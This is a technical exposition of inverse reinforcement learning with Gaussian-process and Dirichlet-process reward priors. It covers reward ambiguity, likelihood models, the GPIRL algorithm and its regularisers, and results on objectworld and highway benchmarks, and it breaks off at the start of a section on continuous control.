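# Gaussian-process and Bayesian nonparametric reward priors for inverse reinforcement learning

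## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and why the prior matters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. It represents those goals as a reward function, which scores each situation by how desirable it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects a high total score. IRL is useful for tasks that people perform easily but struggle to specify, such as driving, and for studying goals themselves, as in models of animal learning. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of the field's early attention to work on a remote-controlled helicopter. Researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train the helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

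Inferring rewards from behaviour is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which rewards are plausible before any behaviour is observed, and update it on the demonstrations to obtain a posterior. The inferred reward therefore depends partly on the prior. From about 2011, several groups used nonparametric priors, which let the complexity of the reward grow with the amount of data. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that can take almost any smooth shape. Others used the Dirichlet process, a clustering model, to infer how many different goals produced a set of demonstrations.

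### Markov decision processes

IRL methods usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and transition probabilities T(s′|s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s. It also has a reward function r(s) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, give the example of a robot that must reach a goal and avoid stairwells. The robot's state is its location and heading, its actions are driving forward, driving backward and turning, and its reward is +1 at the goal, −1 in a stairwell and 0 elsewhere.

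A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random with stated probabilities. The value function gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows the policy:

V(s) = expected value of r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + …, with s₀ = s

The Q-function does the same for a single choice. It is the expected total if the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards:

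Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′

An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Its value functions are written V⋆ and Q⋆, and in each state it picks an action with the largest Q⋆.

In IRL, the learner has S, A, T and γ but not the reward. It has to find a reward that explains the demonstrations D, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Copying the policy would be simpler, but Arora and Doshi point out that a slight change in the transition probabilities can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies and the agent can use it to plan a new policy.

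### Many rewards fit the same actions

An agent moves along a corridor of three cells, left (L), middle (M) and right (R). At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring cell, and moves always succeed. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. An observer sees the agent walk from L to M to R and stay there. The table lists four rewards under which this walk is optimal. The last column gives the optimal behaviour under each reward if a door closes between M and R while the agent is at M.

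| Reward at L, M, R | V⋆ at L, M, R | Door closed, starting at M |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | anything |
| 0, 0, 1 | 8.1, 9, 10 | anything |
| 0, 1, 2 | 17.1, 19, 20 | stay at M |
| 1, 0, 2 | 17.2, 18, 20 | return to L |

Under the constant reward, every policy earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the observed walk is optimal, but so is every other walk. Kim and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that critics of IRL often give this example, since a constant reward rationalises any behaviour. Ruling it out still leaves more than one possible reward. The last two rewards in the table lead to the same actions throughout the open corridor but send the agent to different cells once the door closes.

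The first algorithms already faced this problem. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and treated this degeneracy as a key issue for all three of their methods. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that differences of scale never change the optimal policy, so doubling every reward in the corridor would have no effect on it. Other differences do change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited, where the demonstrations offer little help.

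### Two models of an imperfect demonstrator

A Bayesian method combines the prior P(r) with a likelihood P(D|r), the probability that an agent with reward r would have produced the demonstrations. The posterior is proportional to their product:

P(r|D) ∝ P(D|r) P(r)

Real demonstrators make mistakes, so the likelihood has to leave room for actions that are not optimal. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a Boltzmann distribution, or softmax, over the optimal Q-values:

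P(a|s, r) = exp(ηQ⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(ηQ⋆(s, b)), summed over all actions b

The parameter η (also written α) measures confidence in the demonstrator. At η = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as η grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. In the corridor with rewards 0, 0, 1, Q⋆ at M is 9 for moving right, 8.1 for staying and 7.29 for moving left. The probability of moving right is then 0.63 with η = 1 and 0.99 with η = 5.

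Levine and colleagues use the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues had introduced to IRL in 2008. Here the probability of a whole path is proportional to the exponential of the rewards along it. The action probabilities come from a "soft" value function, in which a logarithm of summed exponentials replaces the maximum over actions:

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over actions

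P(a|s, r) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Taking logarithms and adding up over every state-action pair in the demonstrations gives

log P(D|r) = Σ (Q(s, a) − V(s))

The Boltzmann model scores each action as if the agent would act perfectly from then on, whereas the maximum-entropy model's soft values also allow for the agent's later mistakes. The difference is small in the corridor, where the probability of moving right at M is 0.60 under the maximum-entropy model and 0.63 under the Boltzmann model. The maximum-entropy model also has no η. The scale of the reward plays that role instead, so the agent becomes more predictable as the reward is scaled up.

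Both likelihoods count against the constant reward, under which the move to the right at M has a probability of one third or less. They distinguish much less between the other three rewards in the table. With η = 5, the Boltzmann formula gives every action in the demonstration a probability of at least 0.97 under each of them, so their ranking after one short walk depends mostly on the prior.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for complete ignorance about the reward, a Gaussian or Laplace prior for problems in which most states have negligible reward, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends for planning problems with a few valuable goals. A method can also have a prior without stating one. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward (the MAP estimate) under a Laplace prior, provided that the expert's policy is optimal and fully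 specified.

All of these priors treat the reward of each state as a separate draw, so they give no guidance about the states of a new environment. In one experiment on simulated adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir instead used a prior that correlates the rewards of neighbouring states, meaning states with nearly the same features. For example, whether a door is locked stops mattering once the agent has picked up the treasure chest, so two states that differ only in the lock should then have similar rewards. Much later work on Gaussian processes starts from a similar idea.

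### Linear rewards and where they fail

A feature is a measured property of a state, such as the distance to the nearest police car. Most early methods wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features:

r(s) = w·f(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s)

The learner then only has to find k weights, and the reward carries over to any environment with the same features. This form is in effect a very strong prior, since it gives zero probability to every reward that is not a weighted sum of those features.

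A linear reward cannot represent a bonus that requires two features together. Suppose that features A and B each take the value 0 or 1, and that the true reward is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. A state with only A has reward 0, so the weight on A must be 0, and the same goes for B. The linear reward for a state with both features is then 0, but the true reward is 1. Adding a constant does not help, because under any linear reward the values for "both" and "neither" have the same sum as the values for "A alone" and "B alone". Here the first sum is 1 and the second is 0.

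A compromise with both weights at 1 ranks the joint state highest, but it also rewards A alone, which changes behaviour. With γ = 0.9, an agent that follows it will settle in a state with A alone if the nearest state with both features is seven or more steps further away, whereas an agent with the true reward would continue to the state with both.

For example, a driver may want to avoid high speed only near a police car. A designer can fix the linear model by adding "A and B" as a third feature, and Levine and colleagues expect linear methods to perform about as well as their own when such features are available. But the designer has to know which combinations matter, which is often part of what IRL is supposed to find out.

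### Priors whose complexity grows

The word "nonparametric" is somewhat misleading, because a nonparametric model has more parameters than an ordinary model rather than none. The tutorial *Modern Bayesian Nonparametrics* (Orbanz and Teh, 2011) defines it as a model with an infinite-dimensional parameter space. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (Gershman and Blei, 2011) explains that the analyst fits a single model whose complexity adapts to the data and can increase as more data arrive, instead of fitting several models of different sizes and choosing among them.

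A Gaussian process (GP) is a prior of this kind over functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, define it as a collection of random variables of which every finite subset is jointly Gaussian. In IRL the random variables are rewards, one for each possible feature vector x. Two functions specify the process completely: the mean m(x), which most authors set to zero, and the kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the rewards at x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

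k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ² is the overall variance, and the length-scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the reward can change substantially. With σ = ℓ = 1, the correlation between the rewards at two points is 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.01 at distance 3. If we learn that the reward at one point is 1, the expected reward at distance 1 rises from 0 to 0.61, and the variance there falls from 1 to 0.63. At distance 3 the expected reward is 0.01 and the variance is still almost 1, so the prediction is nearly the same as the prior.

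A linear reward with Gaussian weights is a GP whose kernel is made from products of features. Rasmussen and Williams show that the squared exponential kernel corresponds to a linear model with infinitely many features. A GP with this kernel can represent the "A and B" reward because the values it gives the four combinations of A and B are correlated, but none is determined by the other three. An observer in IRL sees actions but never rewards, so Levine and colleagues had to combine the GP with the maximum-entropy likelihood.

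The Dirichlet process deals with another unknown, the number of separate rewards or goals in the data. Teh, in *Dirichlet Process*, describes it as a distribution over distributions. Each draw from it is a discrete distribution, so samples from that draw often share a value, and those that do form a cluster.

The Chinese restaurant process (CRP) is the resulting rule for assigning items to clusters. Customers enter a restaurant with unlimited tables, one after another. Customer n joins a table where m people already sit with probability m/(n − 1 + α), and starts a new table with probability α/(n − 1 + α). The concentration parameter α is positive, and a larger α produces more tables. In IRL, the customers may be whole demonstrations, with reward functions as tables, or single steps, with subgoals as tables.

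Suppose α = 1 and four customers arrive. In one possible run, the first sits at table 1. The second joins that table or starts another with probability 1/2 each, and joins it. The third joins table 1 with probability 2/3 or starts a new table with probability 1/3, and starts table 2. The fourth joins table 1 with probability 2/4, joins table 2 with probability 1/4 or starts a third with probability 1/4, and joins table 1. This run has probability 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. A run in which the first customer stays alone and the other three share a table has the same probability, because the probability depends only on the table sizes, not on the order of arrival. Statisticians call this property exchangeability.

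Popular tables attract more customers, and new tables become rarer but never stop appearing. With α = 1, the expected number of tables is about 2.1 for four customers, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. Gershman and Blei state that this number grows roughly as α log n, where n is the number of customers. A related distribution, the Indian buffet process, lets each item belong to several groups at once, and IRL researchers have used it to build features.

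Both priors have settings that the user must choose or learn. In *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025) list kernel choice among the fundamental limitations of GP-based learning. They also think the parameter that controls how readily new clusters appear is hard to set well.

### Objectworld, binary world and the expected value difference

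Researchers usually test these methods in small simulated worlds where they wrote the true reward. Levine and colleagues introduced objectworld, a square grid with coloured objects at random positions. The agent can step in four directions or stay in place, and each action has a 30% chance of moving it in a different random direction. Every object has an inner and an outer colour. The features are the distances to the nearest object of each inner and each outer colour, given either as numbers or as yes/no thresholds. The reward is positive in cells that are both within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2, negative where only the first condition holds, and zero elsewhere. The other colours do not affect the reward.

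This reward is a version of "A and B", so a weighted sum of distances cannot express it. It is still a fairly easy test for a smooth prior. Jin and colleagues observe that the rewards form separate clusters in the plane of the two relevant distances, so states with similar distances mostly have the same reward. Their objectworld uses different radii (1 step from a red dot and 3 steps from a blue one), so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Levine and colleagues.

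*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) introduces binary world as a harder test. Each grid cell is randomly blue or red, and a state's features are the nine colours in its 3×3 neighbourhood. The reward is +1 if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. Of the 512 possible neighbourhoods, 126 give +1, 126 give −1, and 260 give 0.

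Changing a fifth cell from red to blue turns a reward of +1 into −1, although the two feature vectors are only distance 1 apart. Two neighbourhoods with four blue cells each have the same reward, but they may have no blue cell in common, which puts them about 2.8 apart. A squared exponential kernel with σ = ℓ = 1 therefore gives the opposite rewards a prior correlation of 0.61 and the equal rewards only 0.02. A linear function of these features cannot represent the reward either, because the effect of one more blue cell depends on how many others are blue. The fourth adds 1, the fifth subtracts 2 and the sixth adds 1.

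Each test suits the method proposed in the paper it comes from. Objectworld favours a reward model that is smooth but nonlinear, and binary world favours a flexible one that need not be smooth in the raw features. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their experiments to be hard for linear methods.

Scoring a learned reward also takes some care. Arora and Doshi explain that comparing it number by number with the true reward is unhelpful, since rescaled rewards produce the same behaviour and nearly identical rewards can produce very different behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree can mislead as well, because a single wrong action may ruin the task. Most of the experiments therefore use the expected value difference (EVD). The experimenter finds the policy π̂ that is optimal for the learned reward and measures how much true reward it loses against the truly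 optimal policy π⋆:

EVD = (expected discounted true reward under π⋆) − (expected discounted true reward under π̂)

A lower expected value difference (EVD) is better, and zero means that the learned reward leads to optimal behaviour. A low EVD in the training environment does not show that the method has found the right reward, so researchers add a transfer test, scoring the learned reward in a new environment with the same features and no new demonstrations. Levine and colleagues used four new random environments for each learned reward and repeated every test eight times.

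The corridor shows why both scores are necessary. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and the learned rewards are 1, 0, 2. In the open corridor, both lead to the same policy, so the EVD is zero. With the door closed and the agent at M, the optimal policy stays there and earns 10, while the policy based on the learned rewards returns to L and earns 1, so the EVD is 9. The EVD requires the true rewards, so nobody can compute it for demonstrators whose goals are unknown.

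## A Gaussian process over rewards: the GPIRL algorithm

Gaussian process regression usually starts from pairs of inputs and measured outputs, such as locations and the temperatures recorded there. A demonstration supplies only the inputs, so Levine and colleagues treat the rewards as unknowns. Their algorithm, Gaussian process inverse reinforcement learning (GPIRL), searches for rewards that make the demonstrated actions probable and are plausible under the Gaussian process prior.

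Levine and colleagues use a prior instead of fitting a separate reward for each state to maximise the maximum-entropy likelihood, because separately fitted rewards would probably have no meaningful structure and would not carry over to new environments.

### The objective

GPIRL starts from n points in feature space, called inducing points. The vector u holds the unknown rewards at these points, and θ stands for the hyperparameters of the kernel. The algorithm looks for the u and θ that maximise

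log P(D|r) + log P(u, θ)

The first part is the log likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model, Σ (Q(s, a) − V(s)), where r is the reward of every state as computed from u. The second part depends on the inducing points but not on the demonstrated actions. Apart from its last term, it is the standard log marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process:

log P(u, θ) = −½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| − (n/2) log 2π + log P(θ)

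Here K is the n × n matrix of prior covariances between the inducing points.

The term −½ uᵀK⁻¹u is strongly negative when similar points have very different rewards. For two inducing points at distance 0.5 under a squared exponential kernel with variance and length-scale 1, rewards of +1 and −1 make this term −8.5, while two rewards of +1 make it −0.5. The opposite rewards therefore score higher overall only if they make the demonstrations about 2,900 times as probable as the equal rewards do. At distance 2 the two values are −1.2 and −0.9, so which rewards score higher depends almost entirely on the demonstrations.

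The term −½ log|K| penalises flexible kernels, because the determinant |K| grows as the kernel lets the rewards at the inducing points vary more independently. This pushes the optimiser towards the smoothest kernel that still explains the actions. The term with 2π is a constant, and P(θ) is a prior on the hyperparameters. In the university lecture slides *Gaussian Process Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh summarises the objective as three terms, which fit the data, regularise u and regularise the hyperparameters, respectively.

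The demonstrations contain actions but no rewards, so GPIRL infers the rewards from the likelihood of the actions. The derivative of this likelihood with respect to a state's reward is positive if the demonstrated actions lead to that state more often than the policy for the current reward would, and negative if they lead there less often (with later visits discounted). Each optimisation step therefore raises rewards where the demonstrator seems to be heading. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the corresponding rule for linear rewards, in which the derivative is the difference between the feature totals in the demonstrations and the totals expected under the learner's policy.

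### One relevance weight per feature

The kernel in GPIRL is a squared exponential with a separate weight λₖ for each feature:

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²), summed over the features k

This form is called automatic relevance detection. β is the overall variance, and each weight is one over the square of a length-scale, so a weight of 4 corresponds to a length-scale of 0.5 and a weight of 0.01 to a length-scale of 10. Two states that differ only in a feature with weight zero must have the same reward, while a large weight lets the rewards differ even when the feature differs only slightly.

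In objectworld, the ideal solution gives positive relevance weights to the distances from outer colours 1 and 2 and zero weight to every other feature. A linear method can also select features by setting weights to zero, but each of its weights fixes the direction and size of an effect. A relevance weight controls only how quickly the reward may change along a feature, without fixing the shape of the effect.

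Under the maximum-entropy model, an agent becomes more predictable as its rewards grow. A large variance β makes large rewards plausible, so, unlike in ordinary regression, it also amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is fairly consistent.

### From inducing points to every state

The likelihood needs a reward for each state, but u gives rewards only at the inducing points. Given u, the Gaussian process supplies a normal distribution for all the other rewards, with

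mean = K(r,u) K⁻¹ u

covariance = K(r,r) − K(r,u) K⁻¹ K(u,r)

The matrix K(r,u) contains the covariances between every state and every inducing point, K(u,r) is its transpose, and K(r,r) contains the covariances between the states. A full treatment would average the likelihood over this distribution of reward functions, but that average has no closed form because each reward function leads to its own planning problem.

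Levine and colleagues replace the distribution with its mean, r = K(r,u) K⁻¹ u, treating its variance as zero. They took this approximation from work on reducing the computation needed for regression. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005), in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*, call it the deterministic training conditional. Levine and colleagues argue that it suits IRL particularly well because the most likely reward in a new environment has the same form as this mean.

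The approximation also limits the model to reward functions that are weighted sums of n bumps, one centred on each of the n inducing points. To keep the model flexible, Levine and colleagues use the features of all states on the demonstrated paths as inducing points, then add random states until they reach a chosen number. More varied demonstrations therefore bring more inducing points, so the reward can still become more complex as the data grows.

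In a small example with one feature x and a kernel with β = λ = 1, the learned rewards are u = +1 at x = 0 and u = −1 at x = 2. The covariance between the two points is exp(−2) = 0.135, and K⁻¹u is (1.157, −1.157). A state at x = 0.5 has covariances of 0.882 and 0.325 with the two points, so its predicted mean reward is 0.882 × 1.157 − 0.325 × 1.157 = 0.65. The table gives the mean and variance for five states. The last column is a cautious score, the mean minus two standard deviations.

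| x | Mean reward | Variance | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.18 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.35 | −1.19 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 5 | −0.01 | 1.00 | −2.01 |

The states at x = 1 and x = 5 have almost the same mean for different reasons. At x = 1 a good point and a bad point are equally close, and their effects cancel. At x = 5 the model has almost no information, so the prediction has returned to the prior mean of zero.

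### The variance that GPIRL discards

GPIRL uses only the column of means. It returns a MAP estimate, the single most probable setting of u and θ, and then plans as if the resulting rewards were certain. In the example, an agent choosing between x = 2 and x = 5 would go to x = 5, because an unfamiliar state with a reward near zero scores higher than a state it has learned to avoid. An agent using the cautious score would go to x = 2.

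Levine and colleagues proposed something similar as future work, a "conservative" policy that seeks high rewards with some degree of certainty and avoids regions of high variance. An interactive system could also use the variance to show the expert which states need more demonstrations.

The variance in the table would not be enough for such a policy, because it measures how far a state lies from the inducing points and is calculated as if the rewards at those points were known. It is exactly zero at x = 0 and x = 2, although in practice the algorithm would have estimated both rewards from only a few actions. It is also zero at the inducing points that GPIRL picks at random, even if no demonstrator visited them. A cautious agent would also need a posterior distribution over u.

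*Variational Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Dilkas, 2019) keeps GPIRL's kernel and inducing points but replaces the single vector u with a normal distribution, whose mean and covariance are fitted to bring it as close as possible to the true posterior. The experiments used tiny problems, the first with three states and two demonstrations of one step each. The learned covariances differed between clear and noisy demonstrations, but they did not reflect how much data there was. This is a serious gap for a system that must request demonstrations until it has enough.

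In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) argue that a point estimate of the reward can be a problem because several rewards may explain the behaviour equally well even with unlimited data, and because real data are limited. They put the distribution over optimal Q-values instead of rewards. A known Q-function gives the reward in one step, as r = Q⋆ − γ × (expected V⋆ at the next state), so their method avoids solving a planning problem for each candidate reward. They use the uncertainty to derive risk-sensitive policies and to choose the starting states of further demonstrations.

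### Fitting u and the kernel together

GPIRL adjusts u, β and the relevance weights at the same time. Each step of the optimisation does the following:

1. Build the matrix K from the current β and relevance weights, and invert it.
2. Compute the reward of every state as r = K(r,u) K⁻¹ u.
3. Solve for the soft value function under these rewards, which gives the action probabilities.
4. Add up the log likelihood of the demonstrated actions and the terms of the Gaussian process.
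5. Compute the derivatives with respect to u and θ, and use them to choose new values.

Levine and colleagues carry out the last step with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients. The objective usually has several local maxima when the algorithm learns the hyperparameters as well as u. An early mistake about which features matter can therefore persist, because u will have adapted to the wrong kernel. Levine and colleagues reduce this risk by rerunning the optimiser from a few random starting points.

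### Why the objective can run to infinity

A more basic difficulty arises because the rewards are not measured. When two inducing points become perfectly correlated, the determinant |K| falls to zero and −½ log|K| rises to infinity. In ordinary regression, two points with different measured outputs cannot become perfectly correlated, because −½ uᵀK⁻¹u would fall faster than the determinant term rises. GPIRL can avoid this penalty by moving u towards zero, as Levine and colleagues explain on their conference poster.

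Without a correction, the best score would again go to a constant reward, which explains nothing about the demonstrations. If u is zero, every state has reward zero and the maximum-entropy model makes all actions equally likely. The demonstrations then have a low but nonzero probability, so the loss in log-likelihood is finite and cannot offset the infinite gain.

Perfect correlation can also arise when the algorithm is working well. If GPIRL correctly gives zero weight to all the distractor colours in objectworld, two inducing points that differ only in those colours coincide, and K has no inverse.

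Levine and colleagues handle coinciding points by assuming that the positions of the inducing points, rather than their rewards, contain noise of variance σ². The expected squared difference between two different points along each feature is then (xₖ − x′ₖ)² + 2σ², which multiplies their covariance by exp(−σ² Σλₖ), while a point's covariance with itself stays at β. Levine and colleagues fix 2σ² at 0.01 because they found that optimising it made no significant difference. With a single relevant feature of weight 1, two coinciding points have a correlation of 0.995, so K is invertible again.

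The noise does not help if all the weights shrink towards zero together, because the factor exp(−σ² Σλₖ) then returns to 1. It does not help if β shrinks either. For these cases Levine and colleagues add a penalty to the prior on the hyperparameters:

−½ tr(K⁻²)

This equals minus half the sum of the squared entries of K⁻¹, which they describe as partial correlations between the inducing points. The entries go to infinity as two points become perfectly dependent. The table shows the effect for two inducing points at distance 2, with β = 1 and the noise included.

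| Relevance weight | Correlation of the two points | −½ log\|K\| | −½ tr(K⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.01 | −1.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.62 | −1,269 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 3.91 | −12.4 million |

The first hundredfold cut in the weight adds about 1.6 to the determinant term and each later one adds about 2.3, so the term grows without bound, but very slowly. The penalty grows about ten-thousandfold with each later cut and easily outweighs the determinant term.

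The penalty also affects ordinary solutions, and its strength depends on where the inducing points lie. If two of them have the same feature value, with β = 1 and a weight of 1, the penalty is about −20,100. Raising β to 100 shrinks it to −2. Closely packed inducing points therefore push the fit towards a larger variance or larger weights, regardless of what the demonstrator did. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this prior depends on the inducing points, but consider it legitimate because they fix the points in advance. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen set a stricter standard for regression, which is that the kernel defining the prior should not depend on the data. GPIRL falls somewhat short of that standard, since most of its inducing points can come from the demonstrated paths.

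The prior has one more part, a penalty of Σ log(λₖ + 1), which Levine and colleagues chose because it worked best among several options. Raising a weight from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the penalty, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds only 0.01. The penalty therefore mainly discourages using additional features and has little effect on features that are already important.

### A warped kernel for sudden changes

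The basic kernel assumes that the reward varies at the same rate everywhere along a feature, but many rewards do not. In objectworld, the reward changes sharply when the distance to outer colour 1 is around 3 cells and hardly at all between 10 and 20. A short length-scale would capture the sharp change, but the model could then predict little about the wide flat region. A long length-scale would blur the change.

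For features with continuous values, Levine and colleagues first pass each feature through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/h))

The centre m and the width h are further hyperparameters. Around m the curve is steep, so small differences in x become large differences in w(x). Far from m the curve is flat, so differences in x almost disappear.

With m = 3 and h = 0.2, for instance, the warping maps distances of 2, 4 and 6 cells to 0.007, 0.993 and 1.000. If the relevance weight is 9, the rewards at 2 and 4 cells have a correlation of 0.01, while the rewards at 4 and 6 cells have a correlation above 0.99. The ordinary kernel with weight 1 gives both pairs a correlation of 0.14. Warping the inputs is more flexible than fitting an S-curve to the reward, because the reward can still rise and fall within the steep region.

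Levine and colleagues adapt the noise term to the warped features and add a parameter that keeps some noise in the flat parts of the curve, where distinct points would otherwise nearly coincide. Optimisation is the harder problem, because as h becomes small, the curve turns into a step, and moving m slightly no longer changes the objective. If the step has formed in the wrong place, the optimiser cannot move it. Optimisation with the warped kernel consistently reached a good solution only with random restarts.

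### Tests on objectworld

Levine and colleagues compared GPIRL with maximum-entropy IRL using linear rewards, a version of that method whose Laplace prior favours few features, and FIRL, their earlier algorithm that builds features from logical combinations. They also tested five methods that search for a reward under which the expert beats other policies by a margin. These methods did consistently worse, so they reported those results in the supplement.

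The main experiments used 32 × 32 objectworlds with two colours and between 4 and 128 demonstrations of 8 steps each. With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that led to behaviour as good as the true reward did. Sixteen demonstrations cover at most 128 of the 1,024 cells. The other methods also improved with more demonstrations but still performed worse than GPIRL. The Laplace prior helped the linear method but did not remove its basic limitation, and FIRL learned an overly complicated reward because it treated the demonstrator's mistakes as optimal choices.

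A second set of experiments fixed the number of demonstrations at 32 and raised the number of colours from 2 to 12. With 12 colours there are 24 distances, of which the reward uses two. The version with yes/no thresholds has 768 features, three times the number of recorded actions. GPIRL continued to perform well as the number of irrelevant features grew, which is good evidence that the relevance weights and the penalties on them suppress those features.

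Two features of the experimental design favoured GPIRL. The demonstrations came from the maximum-entropy policy for the true reward, so GPIRL's likelihood was exactly right. The linear maximum-entropy methods shared this advantage, but FIRL did not. The true reward was also constant within regions with sharp edges, which is the structure Levine and colleagues designed the warped kernel to handle. However, they measured the expected value difference using the best deterministic policy for each learned reward, because using stochastic policies would have put methods not based on the maximum-entropy model at a disadvantage.

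### The highway police task

The other test was a driving simulator with a three-lane highway, 64 car-lengths long in the main experiment. The other vehicles are civilian or police cars and motorcycles, all moving at a constant speed. The agent can change lanes and drive at up to four times that speed. The features are the agent's speed, its lane, and its distances to the nearest vehicle of each kind, ahead and behind, in the various lanes.

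The demonstrator drives as fast as possible but avoids going above twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. The penalty depends on speed and police distance together, so a linear reward cannot express it.

With the yes/no features and 2 to 64 synthetic demonstrations of 32 steps each, GPIRL did only slightly better than the other methods on the training highway but much better on new highways. Levine and colleagues conclude that the other methods had found a reasonable reward but expressed it through the wrong features. On a single stretch of road, a vehicle's position may coincide by chance with some other property of the traffic, and a reward that uses this property works until the vehicles are rearranged. With continuous features, the linear methods had trouble even on the training highway. A second task, in which the demonstrator avoided high speed in the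 rightmost lane, gave similar results.

Levine and colleagues then repeated the police task with 2 to 16 demonstrations by human drivers. Although these were suboptimal, GPIRL performed about as well with them as with the synthetic ones and better than the other methods. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the maximum-entropy model describes human error reasonably well. However, the drivers were carrying out a known policy in a simple simulator. Knowing the policy made scoring possible, but the experiment doesn't show how well GPIRL recovers people's own goals.

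Both environments were deliberately hard for linear rewards, so the size of GPIRL's lead is weak evidence about tasks that already have good features. A follow-up on continuous control, *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012), compares the two kinds of reward more evenly by testing a linear reward and a Gaussian process reward within the same algorithm. The linear version needed fewer demonstrations when the features were suitable, while the Gaussian process version could work with much less expressive features. The Gaussian process prior is therefore worth the extra demonstrations when nobody knows the right features.

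### Comparisons by other researchers

Levine and colleagues released their MATLAB code as an extensible framework, which made GPIRL a convenient baseline for later work. Jin and colleagues used the framework to run GPIRL and several linear methods on their own objectworld. GPIRL again recovered the reward more accurately than the linear methods, although its reward map was still noisy with 64 demonstrations. It also outperformed them on a highway 32 car-lengths long. GPIRL's rewards transferred poorly in binary world, where similar features can have opposite rewards.

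*Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares GPIRL with another kernel method, KPIRL, and a linear one, PIRL, on a different problem. GPIRL came first, KPIRL was typically about 5% behind, and PIRL was last. This test also used a reward designed to be nonlinear in the features, and it left out a neural-network method that the researchers considered unsuitable for their purpose. The small gap between the two kernel methods suggests that much of GPIRL's advantage over linear methods comes from using a kernel, and less from how GPIRL fits it.

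### Computational cost

The optimiser rebuilds and inverts K at every step. Building it takes time proportional to the number of features times n², and inverting it takes time proportional to n³. If every cell of a 32 × 32 objectworld were an inducing point, n would be 1,024. With 128 inducing points, the inversion is 512 times faster. The number of states then affects the Gaussian process calculations only through the size of K(r,u), which grows linearly with the number of states.

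In principle, n only needs to be as large as the complexity of the reward requires. Levine and colleagues note that two well-placed points are enough for a reward with two constant regions. In practice those regions are unknown, so the points have to cover the feature space. Osa and colleagues regard the choice of points as particularly important because it affects the running time and whether the model can represent the true reward.

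Inducing points do not reduce the computation needed for planning. Each optimisation step computes the soft value function for the current reward by sweeping repeatedly over all states and actions. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A robot arm with six joints and ten positions per joint has a million states, even without joint velocities. Arenz (2013), in *Inverse Optimal Control*, concludes that this calculation makes GPIRL infeasible for continuous or high-dimensional state spaces.

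## Gaussian-process rewards for continuous control, preferences and bad examples

Planning in GPIRL takes a lot of computation. GPIRL also assumes that every demonstration is an attempt to collect a high reward, so it cannot use examples of what to avoid. Several later methods kept a Gaussian process but removed one of these limitations.

### A local approximation for continuous control

In continuous control, a demonstration is a starting state and a sequence of actions, such as the torques on each joint of an arm at every time step. Let a be the whole sequence and R(a) the total reward along the resulting path. Under the maximum-entropy model,

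P(a) = exp R(a) / ∫ exp R(b) db

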